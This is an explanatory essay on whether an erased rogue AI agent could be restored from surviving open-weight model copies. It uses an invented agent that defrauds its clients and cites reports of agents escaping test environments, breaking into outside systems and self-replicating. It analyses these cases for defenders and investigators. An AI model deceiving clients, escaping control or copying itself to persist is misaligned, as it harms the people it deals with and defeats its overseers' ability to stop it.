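# Whether surviving copies of its weights let a destroyed AI agent be restored

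## The question and the parts of an autonomous agent

An autonomous AI agent is a computer system that works on a task over many steps with little human direction. Its core is a large language model, a program that produces text. Other software connects the model to services it can use, such as a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. A rogue agent is an AI agent acting outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it.

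Even if people find the machines a rogue agent runs on, stop it and delete everything it has stored, copies of its model will often survive elsewhere. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and several companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Thousands of people who have never heard of the agent may therefore have copies. The question is whether the agent would come back if one of them ran the weights again.

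One answer is that an agent survives as long as its weights do. The weights hold what the model learned in training, including its language ability, programming skill and habits of response. They also cost more to produce than the surrounding software, which is often public. Much of the worry about self-replicating AI has therefore focused on models that copy their own weights to outside machines. On this view, deleting an agent that runs on a public model only interrupts it, because other copies of the weights survive.

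The opposite answer is that wiping an agent's running copies and records removes it, whatever happens to the weights. This follows from the definition of an agent in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026). The paper starts from a personal agent that moves from a laptop to a server and switches models, but that its user still considers the same agent. It then addresses whether a change of model means "did the agent migrate or die?" It defines the agent as an identity, a memory and an executable body of code, with the model as a replaceable part. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) builds a benchmark on the same distinction, holding the body fixed and varying the model. Both works deal with agents whose files remain after the model is replaced. A wiped rogue agent is the reverse case, because only its model survives. The definition implies that such an agent is gone, but no experiment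 has shown this.

Both answers have problems. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Northeastern University's Bau Lab, lists two agents, Ash and Quinn, that both run on the model Kimi K2.5. Ash manages a chat server for experiments, and Quinn researches and summarises AI news. If weights alone made the agent, Ash and Quinn would be one agent, and deleting all of Ash's files would remove no part of it. The second answer may settle by definition something that defenders need to find out. If the agent did harm because of a tendency that training had put into the model, deleting its notes would leave that tendency in every copy.

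### An invented agent and its parts

Pedlar, an agent invented to illustrate the question, runs on a published model, rents its own servers, and pays for them by doing small translation and programming jobs online. It keeps notes on its clients, its other contacts and its plans for the coming months, and it holds a cryptocurrency wallet. The person who started Pedlar has lost control of it, and it has begun to defraud some of its clients. Investigators then find every server, stop every process and erase every disk and backup, including the notes and the only copy of the wallet's key. Later, a stranger downloads the same model and runs it.

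Pedlar's weights are the billions of numerical values that training adjusted and that represent the model's knowledge, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. They stay fixed while the model runs, unless someone trains it further. A checkpoint is the weights as they stood at one moment of training. "The same weights" has to mean the same checkpoint, because people keep modifying published models. Users have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to ifeng's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Pedlar runs on an unaltered public checkpoint. If someone had trained its copy further, the public files would no longer match it, and the altered checkpoint might have been lost with the servers.

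An instance is one running process of a model. Each instance has its own context, which is the text the model receives at a given step: instructions, recent history and any notes the software has retrieved. A single checkpoint can support thousands of instances at once, but nothing in one instance's context reaches the others unless a channel connects them.

The scaffold, which many developers call a harness, is the software that calls the model in a loop and gives it tools. Mozilla's definition includes tools, memory, permissions, isolated environments for running code, and the coordination of steps, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). Two agents with identical weights can differ a good deal in what they manage to do if only one has a scaffold that provides a browser and a long memory.

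A persona is the character a model enacts, and it comes from both training and instructions. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with unmodified weights. Ada's software inserts a document into every session that sets out eleven values and a manner of speaking, and it repeats a fixed statement of identity in every call to the model. The paper calls this design model-agnostic, meaning that the software could do the same with another model. The resulting character might differ, however, because the other model would have been trained differently.

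An agent's durable state is the instructions, memory files, logs and unfinished work it has stored outside the weights. Credentials are the passwords, tokens and cryptographic keys that let the agent use accounts and funds. Pedlar's notes are part of its durable state, and the key to its wallet is a credential.

### One step of the agent

A step begins when something triggers the scaffold, perhaps a message or a timer. Suppose a client asks Pedlar to translate an attached document by Friday. The scaffold assembles a context from the standing instructions, the client's message, a list of available tools and a stored note that this client was late paying in June, and passes that text to the model. The model uses the context and the weights to compute an output, which is also only text, such as a request to open the document.

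The scaffold then carries out the request, using credentials if the action needs them. It adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating the cycle until the translation is sent. The model may also produce a line such as "delivered Thursday, invoice outstanding", which the scaffold writes to a memory file. The context can then disappear. When the client next writes, the scaffold finds the line and adds it to the model's new context, because the model would otherwise have no record of the job.

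None of this has changed the weights. After a year of work, Pedlar's checkpoint would still be identical to the copy a stranger downloaded on the first day. The Bau Lab agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that keeps instructions and memory in plain text files, and the lab sums up their situation in the rule "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen."

### Why nobody can call the weights back

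*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that downloading them moves control over the model's use from the publisher to the holder. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and can stop serving them. @IT reports that Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, after a US export order barred foreign nationals from using its model Claude Fable 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. A publisher cannot disable copies of open weights on other people's disks. It also cannot count them, so no search could establish that every copy was gone.

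Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 to researchers whom it approved individually. On 3 March someone uploaded the weights as a torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file directly from one another, and a link spread from the message board 4chan. Three days later Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, which removed the copies Meta had named. GitHub, a site for sharing code, took down a download script later that month. These removals did not affect copies already on private machines. In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive that models like LLaMA, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". The senators were arguing a case, but what has happened since fits their prediction. The timeline in Lambert's lecture of October 2026 links to a copy of the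 largest LLaMA on Hugging Face, under an account that is not Meta's. This is weak evidence about what a determined owner could suppress, because Meta may have stopped objecting after publishing several successors. The torrent is better evidence, because it had no single host that Meta could ask to remove it.

The models now in circulation are far stronger than LLaMA. Three estimates, made by different methods, put open-weight models between two and six months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, it put Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best proprietary models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. According to ifeng,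 Hugging Face's autumn survey found a lag of two to five months on some benchmarks and counted over three million public models on the site.

Someone who has the weights may still be unable to run them. The checkpoint of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes in 96 files, and one widely used serving program requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla says most people who have the model cannot run it. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one processor scored 23 points below. A stranger with an ordinary computer could restore a weak agent's model fairly easily, but restoring a strong one takes rented or borrowed hardware that somebody has to pay for.

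### What might come back

"Restored" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement between the two plain answers comes from not specifying which one is meant. Four things might return with Pedlar.

- Capability is what the agent can do. Pedlar could translate contracts, write working programs and manage a server. Much of this depends on the weights, though the scaffold's tools and the available hardware set limits on it.
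- Disposition is what the agent tends to do. Pedlar tended to deceive clients when money ran short. Its training might have produced that tendency, or its instructions, or a year of accumulated notes in which deception had paid off.
- Project is what the agent knew and planned. Pedlar had a list of clients who never checked invoices, a half-finished program, and a plan to move to cheaper servers in the spring.
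- Position is what the agent controlled, which in Pedlar's case meant its server leases, its accounts, the money in its wallet and the trust of people who answered its messages.

Some of these four parts can survive when others are lost. The coins in Pedlar's wallet are entries in a public ledger, so they remain there after the investigators have destroyed the key, but nobody can spend them. If a restarted Pedlar somehow recovered its old notes, it would have its project again but still no money. A thief who had copied the key before the raid would have part of Pedlar's position but not the agent.

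A continuation is a restarted agent that has the old agent's durable state and takes up its work. A fresh agent is a new agent run from the same weights without that state. The stranger in the example has only the public model, so they can start only a fresh agent, whose first context would contain no record of a client, debt or plan. Bau Lab describes its newly deployed agents as generic, and reports that after a week each has acquired an email account, a browser, a social media presence and a good deal of written memory. Pedlar accumulated the same kind of state on a larger scale over its year of work.

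Real cases may fall between the two. Investigators could miss a backup from March, and an agent restarted from it would be a partial continuation of Pedlar, with old plans and lapsed passwords. Someone who had corresponded with Pedlar could also write new instructions describing its manner and business. The result might convince former clients, but it would be a new agent with a borrowed persona, containing nothing that Pedlar had stored. It therefore matters to defenders how complete the wipe was, which neither plain answer covers.

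### Whether it has happened

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of someone restoring a rogue agent after defenders had eradicated it. Press accounts of the past year's loss-of-control incidents, such as Kommersant's *Как ИИ выходил из-под контроля за последний год* and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*, mainly describe agents that left test environments and broke into outside systems. The best-known of these are the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI said it had contained them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* (2026). Experts who spoke to Scientific American doubted that "rogue" was the right word for them.

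This absence is weak evidence that restoration is difficult. OpenAI had not published the weights of the models behind the July break-in, so no outsider could have run them again. An agent like Pedlar, which runs on a public model and earns modest amounts, would draw much less attention than a break-in at a well-known company. If someone started a fresh agent from its weights, an observer would have little to distinguish it from any other new agent on the same model.

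## What each part holds and whether it can be replaced

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Those probabilities depend on the weights and the context:

P(next token | weights, context)

The bar means "given". Software called a decoder then picks a token and adds it to the context, and the computation starts again.

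*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. The model combines numbers that represent the context with numbers fixed in training to produce raw scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. It converts these to probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which gives 64, 20, 14 and 2 per cent. The decoder usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the conversion. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads the chances more evenly, so looking up the order has an 87 per cent chance at a temperature of 0.5 and a 45 per cent chance at 2.

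The same weights would have produced different scores with a different context. Because Pedlar's weights never changed, anything it learned during its year of work had to reach the model through the context. When the client who paid late in June wrote again, the stored note made a reply asking for a deposit more probable. A stranger who gives the same weights the same message without the note will get the reply the model would give any client. But if someone recovered all of Pedlar's files and rebuilt the same context, the model would compute the same probabilities as before the raid, apart from small rounding differences.

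### Why nobody can replay the agent exactly

Even with the same probabilities, two runs can produce different text. The decoder's random draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats exactly if it starts from the same internal state. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a run will repeat if the weights, the context, the decoder's settings, the generator's state and the numerical details of the computation all stay the same. Pedlar's generator state disappeared with its processes.

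Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws by making the decoder take the most probable token every time, but the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 as New York City.

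The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. If it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition inside the model. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks. Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. With the rewritten operations, a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

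Hardware has a similar effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always taking the most probable token, and found that outputs still varied. Using 32 bits per number, which is more precise than usual, removed nearly all the variation. The problem persists in ordinary use, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the effect as large enough to invalidate benchmark results that ignore it. A stranger running Pedlar's model on other machines, under a different load, should expect different text even from identical files.

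This is no great obstacle to restoring an agent, since the original could not have repeated itself exactly either. It is a bigger obstacle to regenerating Pedlar's lost notes by running the weights again. That would require every client's message, every web page Pedlar read and every random draw from a whole year. One wrong token early on could lead to a different action, result and record, and the error would spread from there. Guessing the notes is hopeless too, because Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of only 20 tokens. The model could easily write plausible notes for a small translation business, but they would describe clients who do not exist.

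### Sizes and copies

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group Palisade Research, treats a working copy of an agent as its weights, harness and prompt. Pedlar also had memory files, keys and accounts. These parts differ enormously in size.

Engineers call the individual weights parameters. A model with 122 billion of them, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, takes up about 122 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and twice that at two bytes.

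The text that makes an agent a particular agent can be tiny compared with the weights. Paul, a personal agent that Fraile Navarro (2026) studied in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, had standing instructions of 44,654 characters. The harness supplied 27,478 of those to any agent that ran on it. The other 17,176, about 17 kilobytes or six printed pages, contained Paul's persona and its own instructions. Anthropic has not published the size of the closed model Paul ran on, but the weights of a 122-billion-parameter model would be about seven million times larger than that text.

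A 256-bit wallet key is even smaller, at 32 bytes. The weights are nearly four billion times its size.

Whether a part can be replaced depends on how many copies exist and whether anyone could make it again, not on its size. Anyone can download the 122 gigabytes again, but the only copy of Pedlar's 32-byte key was lost with its servers. Size does affect how a wipe might fail, since investigators are unlikely to overlook 122 gigabytes on a disk but might well overlook 17 kilobytes in an old backup.

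The parts may also be in different places. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes a design that transfers public code through a version-control system and private memory through encrypted backups, and keeps passwords and keys in a separate store on each machine. Investigators who erase one of these may leave the others intact.

### The scaffold

Someone rebuilding an OpenClaw agent could install the same public software as its first owner. But the same weights can achieve much more or much less depending on the choice of scaffold.

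The clearest figures come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve every game. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. The best score was 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long.

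Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, so they are not quite a like-for-like comparison. The gap remains when the setting is the same:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

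With the Provider Adapter harness, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score, but switching harnesses changed it by at least 35 points at every reasoning setting. The better harness also cost less to run.

OpenAI had found the same pattern in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score suggested, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with OpenAI's result.

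An agent restored from Pedlar's weights alone could therefore be much weaker than the original, or stronger if public scaffolds have improved since Pedlar began. The size of the difference is hard to predict from puzzle games, which ARC Prize describes as tightly bounded. Translating contracts may depend less on the harness than playing these games does. The two harnesses also differed mainly in what they kept from one step to the next, so the gap between them reflects the value of short-term memory as well as the quality of the software.

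An agent may have written part of its own scaffold. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and the model wrote tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added others that handled combat and predicted the guards' movements. Agents at Bau Lab set up their own e-mail software. They also wrote a startup script after a restart removed files their browser needed. No public repository would contain such additions. If Pedlar's additions were lost, the same model could probably write similar ones, but it would first have to run into the same problems.

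### Instructions and memory

OpenClaw keeps the text specific to an agent in a handful of files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, values and manner of speaking. AGENTS.md is an operating manual covering when to speak, what to avoid and how to keep records. TOOLS.md has notes on the agent's machine and services. The agent writes a log each day and occasionally copies whatever seems important into MEMORY.md, its long-term memory.

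According to Bau Lab, the software inserts AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md into the context at every turn. AGENTS.md contains an instruction for the model to open the other files when a session starts. An agent restored with its long-term memory but without AGENTS.md might never open the memory file, unless the person restoring it noticed it was missing and added an instruction.

Some of this text is easy to replace. A stranger could write a usable operating manual in an afternoon, or take one from another agent. Someone who had dealt with Pedlar for months could write a fair description of its manner. Its memory is harder to replace. A patient person could rebuild part of the business from clients' inboxes, which would show the jobs Pedlar had accepted and what it had promised. But there would be no record there of which clients Pedlar had marked as never checking invoices, because it had no reason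 to tell anyone.

The notes were incomplete even before the raid. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) explains that when a conversation outgrows the context, the software replaces older messages with a summary, and whatever the summary leaves out is lost. Users of persistent agents notice this when an agent asks a question they answered an hour before. Recovering Pedlar's files would bring back only what Pedlar had saved.

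Menon argues that most agents keep their identity in a single store of memory, so deleting the store destroys the identity. He contrasts this with people who lose the ability to form new memories but keep their skills, habits and emotional attachments. He proposes spreading an agent's identity over several files, including one for procedures that have worked, so that part of the identity would survive if some files were lost.

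The argument is right about Pedlar's clients and plans, but too strong about its behaviour. Menon defines an "identity anchor" as stored data whose survival is enough to preserve recognisable parts of an agent's characteristic behaviour. Weights could meet that definition, because they hold Pedlar's skills and perhaps some of its inclinations. They are a poor identity anchor for Pedlar in particular only because thousands of other agents share them.

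Menon also proposes measuring continuity by comparing the probabilities of an agent's responses at two times, using a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. The agent counts as continuous if the distance stays below some threshold. For a restarted Pedlar, the result would depend heavily on the questions. The old and new agents might be almost indistinguishable when translating a paragraph, but their answers would have little in common if they were asked what a certain client owed. Menon's paper is conceptual and does not test the deletion of a memory store, so it gives no figure for how far apart the two would be.

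### Keys, accounts and funds

Software on Pedlar's server generated its wallet key at random, long after the model's publisher had finished training, so the weights contain no trace of it. Guessing the key would not work, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys. A computer that tried a trillion every second would need more than 10⁵⁷ years to try them all. A more capable model would have no better chance of guessing the key, because a random number has no pattern to discover.

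Accounts work differently because an account is an entry in a company's records, and a password is only one way of getting the company to grant access. The company can cancel the password or close the account even if someone still has the password. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* relies on revocation or some other control outside the agent to stop a malicious copy that has working credentials, a case its own safeguards do not cover.

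A company can also restore access after a password is lost. A fresh agent would have trouble asking, because it would not know that the account existed or what name it was under. The person who started Pedlar might succeed, especially if they had opened the account in their own name. Whoever regained the mailbox would also regain much of the project, because a year of correspondence was on the mail company's servers, not on the disks the investigators erased. A complete wipe therefore has to include the data that other companies hold in an agent's accounts.

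Whether money can be recovered depends on who holds it. The coins in Pedlar's own wallet are lost with the key unless a copy of the key survives. If Pedlar had left a balance with an exchange or a payment company, that company would still have the money and a record of it. Recovery would then require the company's cooperation, since it could freeze the balance, return it to defrauded clients, or release it to someone who showed a right to it.

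Pedlar would gradually lose other parts of its position even if nobody acted against them. Server leases end when nobody pays. Clients who trusted a familiar address have no reason to trust a new one, even if the same model writes the messages.

### What each loss would do to Pedlar

Each row of the table covers the loss of one part, assuming everything else survives. The last row is the case of the stranger with the public model.

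| What Pedlar loses | Capability | Disposition | Project | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy of the weights | Becomes that of whichever model replaces them | Changes with the new model's training, though the instructions and notes still apply | Survives in the notes | Survives |
| Scaffold | Stops until someone installs another, then depends on how good it is | Mostly survives | Survives, but the model cannot read it until then | Survives, but the model cannot use it until then |
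| Persona and instructions | Mostly survives | Loses whatever the instructions produced | Survives in the notes | Survives |
| Memory files and logs | Keeps general skill, loses methods learned on the job | Loses whatever the notes produced | Mostly gone, apart from what clients and companies hold | Survives, but Pedlar has no record of what the accounts are for |
| Wallet key | Survives | Survives | Survives, though plans that need the money stall | Loses the coins |
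| Access to accounts | Loses the services behind some tools | Survives | Mostly survives | Loses the accounts and any balance in them, unless the companies restore access |
| Everything except the weights | Returns once someone supplies a scaffold and hardware | Keeps only what training put into the model | Gone | Gone |

The disposition column is the least certain, because each possible source of Pedlar's tendency to deceive would survive a different loss.

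Losing the weights would do less damage to Pedlar's business than losing the notes and keys. If every copy of its model were lost, another model could read the files, answer the clients and spend the money, though perhaps less well. A new agent with only the weights would have the skill to run a translation business but would have to build one from scratch.

### Agents that train on their own experience

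The account so far assumes fixed weights. An agent could also train its model on its own records, a form of continual learning. The training would adjust the weights to make replies that had worked before more probable. Pedlar's model might then mention a client's habits without a note about them in the context, because its weights would have changed.

This kind of training can leave the original weights unchanged and store the change in a separate file called an adapter. A common type represents the change to a large grid of numbers as the product of two thin grids. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16,777,216 numbers, while two thin grids of 4,096 by 16 contain 131,072 in total, less than one per cent as many. If the same proportion held throughout a 122-gigabyte model, the adapter would take up about a gigabyte. It would work properly only with the checkpoint it was made for, but if that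 checkpoint was public, anyone who found the adapter could combine the two.

A surviving checkpoint then holds only what the model had learned by the date it was saved. Suppose that Pedlar had trained its model on its logs in March, June and September. The public checkpoint is older than all three sessions, so anyone who ran it would get a model that had learned nothing from Pedlar's logs. A copy that leaked in July would contain what the model had learned up to June, possibly including a stronger tendency to deceive, if deception had worked. It would contain nothing about a client who first wrote in August. Even if every memory file were lost, an agent started from that copy would be something between a fresh agent and a continuation of Pedlar.

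Weights are also a less exact record than notes. A model trained on a year of invoices might learn how Pedlar priced its work and still get the amount of a particular debt wrong. Later training can also erode what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. But models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. If Pedlar's logs had contained a password or the wallet key, a checkpoint trained on them might reveal it. Companies can cancel a password that may have leaked, but the only safe course with a wallet key is to move the coins.

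Self-training would also conflict with the definition in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, which treats the model as a replaceable part, because replacing a self-trained model would delete some of the agent's memory. The definition suits the agents it was written for, since that design, OpenClaw and Menon's own software all store what an agent learns in files. Training also takes considerably more computing power than running a model, so an agent on Pedlar's income might not be able to afford it.

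Investigators can tell which case they are dealing with if they check before erasing the disks. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the weights on Pedlar's servers have the same hash as the published ones, and the disks and backups contain no adapter, Pedlar's year of experience is not in the weights that everyone else has. If the hashes differ, the investigators have to find out whether the altered weights were copied elsewhere.

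## When a restarted system counts as the same agent

Suppose the hashes match, so Pedlar ran on the ordinary public checkpoint, and a stranger starts that checkpoint on a rented server the next day. Whether the stranger has restarted Pedlar depends on what the name referred to. People who study AI agents have identified the agent with its weights, its durable state, its persona, or a handful of text files. The investigators destroyed Pedlar according to only some of these accounts, though a defender may not have to choose between them.

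### The agent as its weights

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, writes in *Persona self-replication experiment* that classical AI safety usually ignores the question of what the agent is and assumes that "the AI" means the weights. In his essay *The Pando Problem*, he calls this probably the most common view in the field, where people ask whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.

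The view suits that worry because, if a closed model escaped from a company, every rogue copy would descend from the stolen weights and have any harmful tendency that training had produced. For Pedlar, the view implies that the raid changed almost nothing.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the idea that people are talking to a model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises his reasons. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere. It does not change during a conversation, whereas an instance does. Its behaviour also varies so much between contexts that no single set of beliefs and desires describes it.

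The last of these reasons counts most heavily in Pedlar's case. The weights account would merge Pedlar with every honest agent on the same checkpoint, just as it would merge Ash and Quinn. Kulveit points out that the weights behind the polite character Claude could also support a sneaky one, which he calls Fraud. His essay takes its title from Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens growing from one root system. Felling one tree leaves the others standing, and Kulveit sees no obvious answer to whether the individual is the tree or the grove. When the investigators destroyed Pedlar, they did the equivalent of felling one tree. If Pedlar's dishonesty came from the weights, the weights account correctly implies that other agents on the same checkpoint could be a risk too. But that is a claim about the source of the dishonesty, and it could be true even if Pedlar is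 gone.

### The agent as its durable state

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* gives the most developed version of the opposite account. It writes the lasting part of an agent at time t as

P(t) = (I(t), M(t), B(t))

I is the identity record, which includes the agent's name, relationships and values. M is its private memory, including unfinished work. B is its body, meaning the code, prompts, tools and policies that make up the agent's own software. The replaceable part is

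E(t) = (R(t), H(t), D(t))

where R is the reasoner, usually a language model, H is the harness that runs it, and D is the host machine. In this scheme the harness is a general product such as OpenAI's Codex, and the body is the agent's own software around it. Chat accounts and email addresses are replaceable too.

The lasting part can change over time, as long as each version can be shown to descend from the one before. When an agent only moves to a new model or machine, its identity and body must stay at the same version, and its new memory must continue the old one. By the same test, the paper counts a restarted process as the same agent, one saved state running in two places as replicas with a shared lineage, and a copy set up under independent control as a new agent.

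The best argument for this account is that behaviour cannot show which system is the legitimate successor. A successor running on a new model may write differently from the original, and a stolen copy may answer every question about its identity correctly. Only a record of descent, together with a decision about who may continue the work, distinguishes the two.

The paper's system, Enoch, has an open-source body that anyone can install. Each installation has its own private identity and memory, so "Copying the body alone does not copy the agent." This applies even more clearly to public weights, which this account places outside the agent. On this view, the stranger has not restarted Pedlar, because nothing in P(t) survived the raid.

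### What the migration study found

The paper reports tests of its design on working agents. One established agent, with a real memory, moved from a laptop to a desktop and back. It then switched from GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex to Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and finally from the chat service Slack to Telegram. The hashes of its identity and memory, its body version and the identifiers of 22 past tasks all stayed the same.

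In a separate test, an agent began a task on a laptop and finished it on a desktop. One model call on the laptop put four records into a standard form, and the software saved the result and moved it to the desktop. A second call there added up the records correctly.

In the largest test, agents moved from Codex to an assistant called Muse and back. Each agent had a new identity, a short sum to finish and two phrases to remember. Five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did a qualifying run and five control runs in which the agent stayed on its original machine. In one further run, the experimenters killed the Muse process before it replied. The task resumed from its saved state, and the software rejected a reply carrying the old request's code. After each move, the old installation blocked the agent from running.

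These results are good for moving files and permissions, but they provide little evidence about behaviour. The tasks were simple sums that needed no tools, and a person supervised every Muse run. The switch to Claude changed the model and the harness together, so nobody can separate their effects. All the tests used versions of one code base, and the experimenters ran the program that checked the results. The paper claims only mechanical continuity and disclaims any finding that the agents behaved alike before and after.

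It also did not test a detached copy running outside its owner's control, which is the case closest to a rogue agent. The paper's account relies heavily on authority: two copies may have identical memories, but only the one approved by the agent's custodians is the continuation. That rule is sensible for the owner of a personal assistant, but nobody with a right to direct Pedlar would approve a successor. If a thief found a backup from March and started it, under this account the result would be an unauthorised copy, even though it would still know which clients never checked their invoices.

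### What a change of model loses

Chalmers reaches a similar position on the model by a different argument. He argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. He says it has "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that describe its behaviour without settling whether it has a mind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* explains the idea with an online shopping cart. Servers around the world may take turns running the cart, but the shopper uses one cart throughout.

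Conversations work similarly. One reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server handles many other conversations at once. On Chalmers' view, the thread continues even if the company switches models, as long as the new model takes over the context. Someone with a recovered log could therefore continue one of Pedlar's threads on any model, but the stranger has no log and can only begin a new thread.

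Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model breaks more connections than this account allows for. As a model reads a context, it computes and stores values for each token. Later tokens draw on these values, which do not appear in the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, the 101st token has 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens (8 groups of stored values × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens), and each link carries 128 numbers.

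Some of the stored values represent plans. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A representation of the word "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the new line, which then ended in "a starving rabbit". If the company had switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model would have read the transcript and made its own plan, perhaps for a line ending in "habit".

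If a conversation moves to another server with the same weights, the new server usually rebuilds the stored values by rereading the transcript. The rebuilt values match the originals except for small rounding differences. Beckmann and Butlin leave open whether this resumes the old instance or creates a new one that repeats its history. They conclude that if the model changes, the conversation has had two minds in succession.

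So surviving weights are most useful to someone who also has the context. Suppose the investigators missed a complete log of one unfinished job. From that log, the public checkpoint could rebuild nearly everything the old instance had computed about the job, possibly including an unwritten plan to overcharge the client. Another model would have only the log's text. This restoration is limited, however, because it covers only one context, and Pedlar's year of work ran through many.

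The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that the same AI participant lasts through even one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of computation to the next, and that this is too little to make a persisting individual. The evidence about stored plans weakens his premise that nothing else links the steps. His conclusion would not help Pedlar's clients, because a system can send a false invoice even if no individual persists from one step to the next.

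### The agent as a persona

Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that people can re-identify and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They think personas are strong candidates for what distinguishes one mind from another in a language model, because personas explain consistent behaviour where it occurs. They consider two versions of this view, one that ties the persona to a single instance and another that ties it to the model. Kulveit goes further and allows one character to run on several models.

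Some evidence suggests that different models organise characters in similar ways. Lu and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Butlin describe, had three open models play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and recorded the average internal activity for each role. Four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles in Google's Gemma 2 27B, though a Qwen model needed eight and a Llama model 19. The most important dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon, and the roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 across the models.

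That makes it more plausible that a character could move between models, but it doesn't show that any particular character has. Kulveit expects that training a second model on enough of a character's output would reproduce the character fairly faithfully, and he and his colleagues have tried it with one persona. He also warns that "Personas aren't just prompts". Users who pasted their conversations with GPT-4o companions into other models did not reliably get the same character back.

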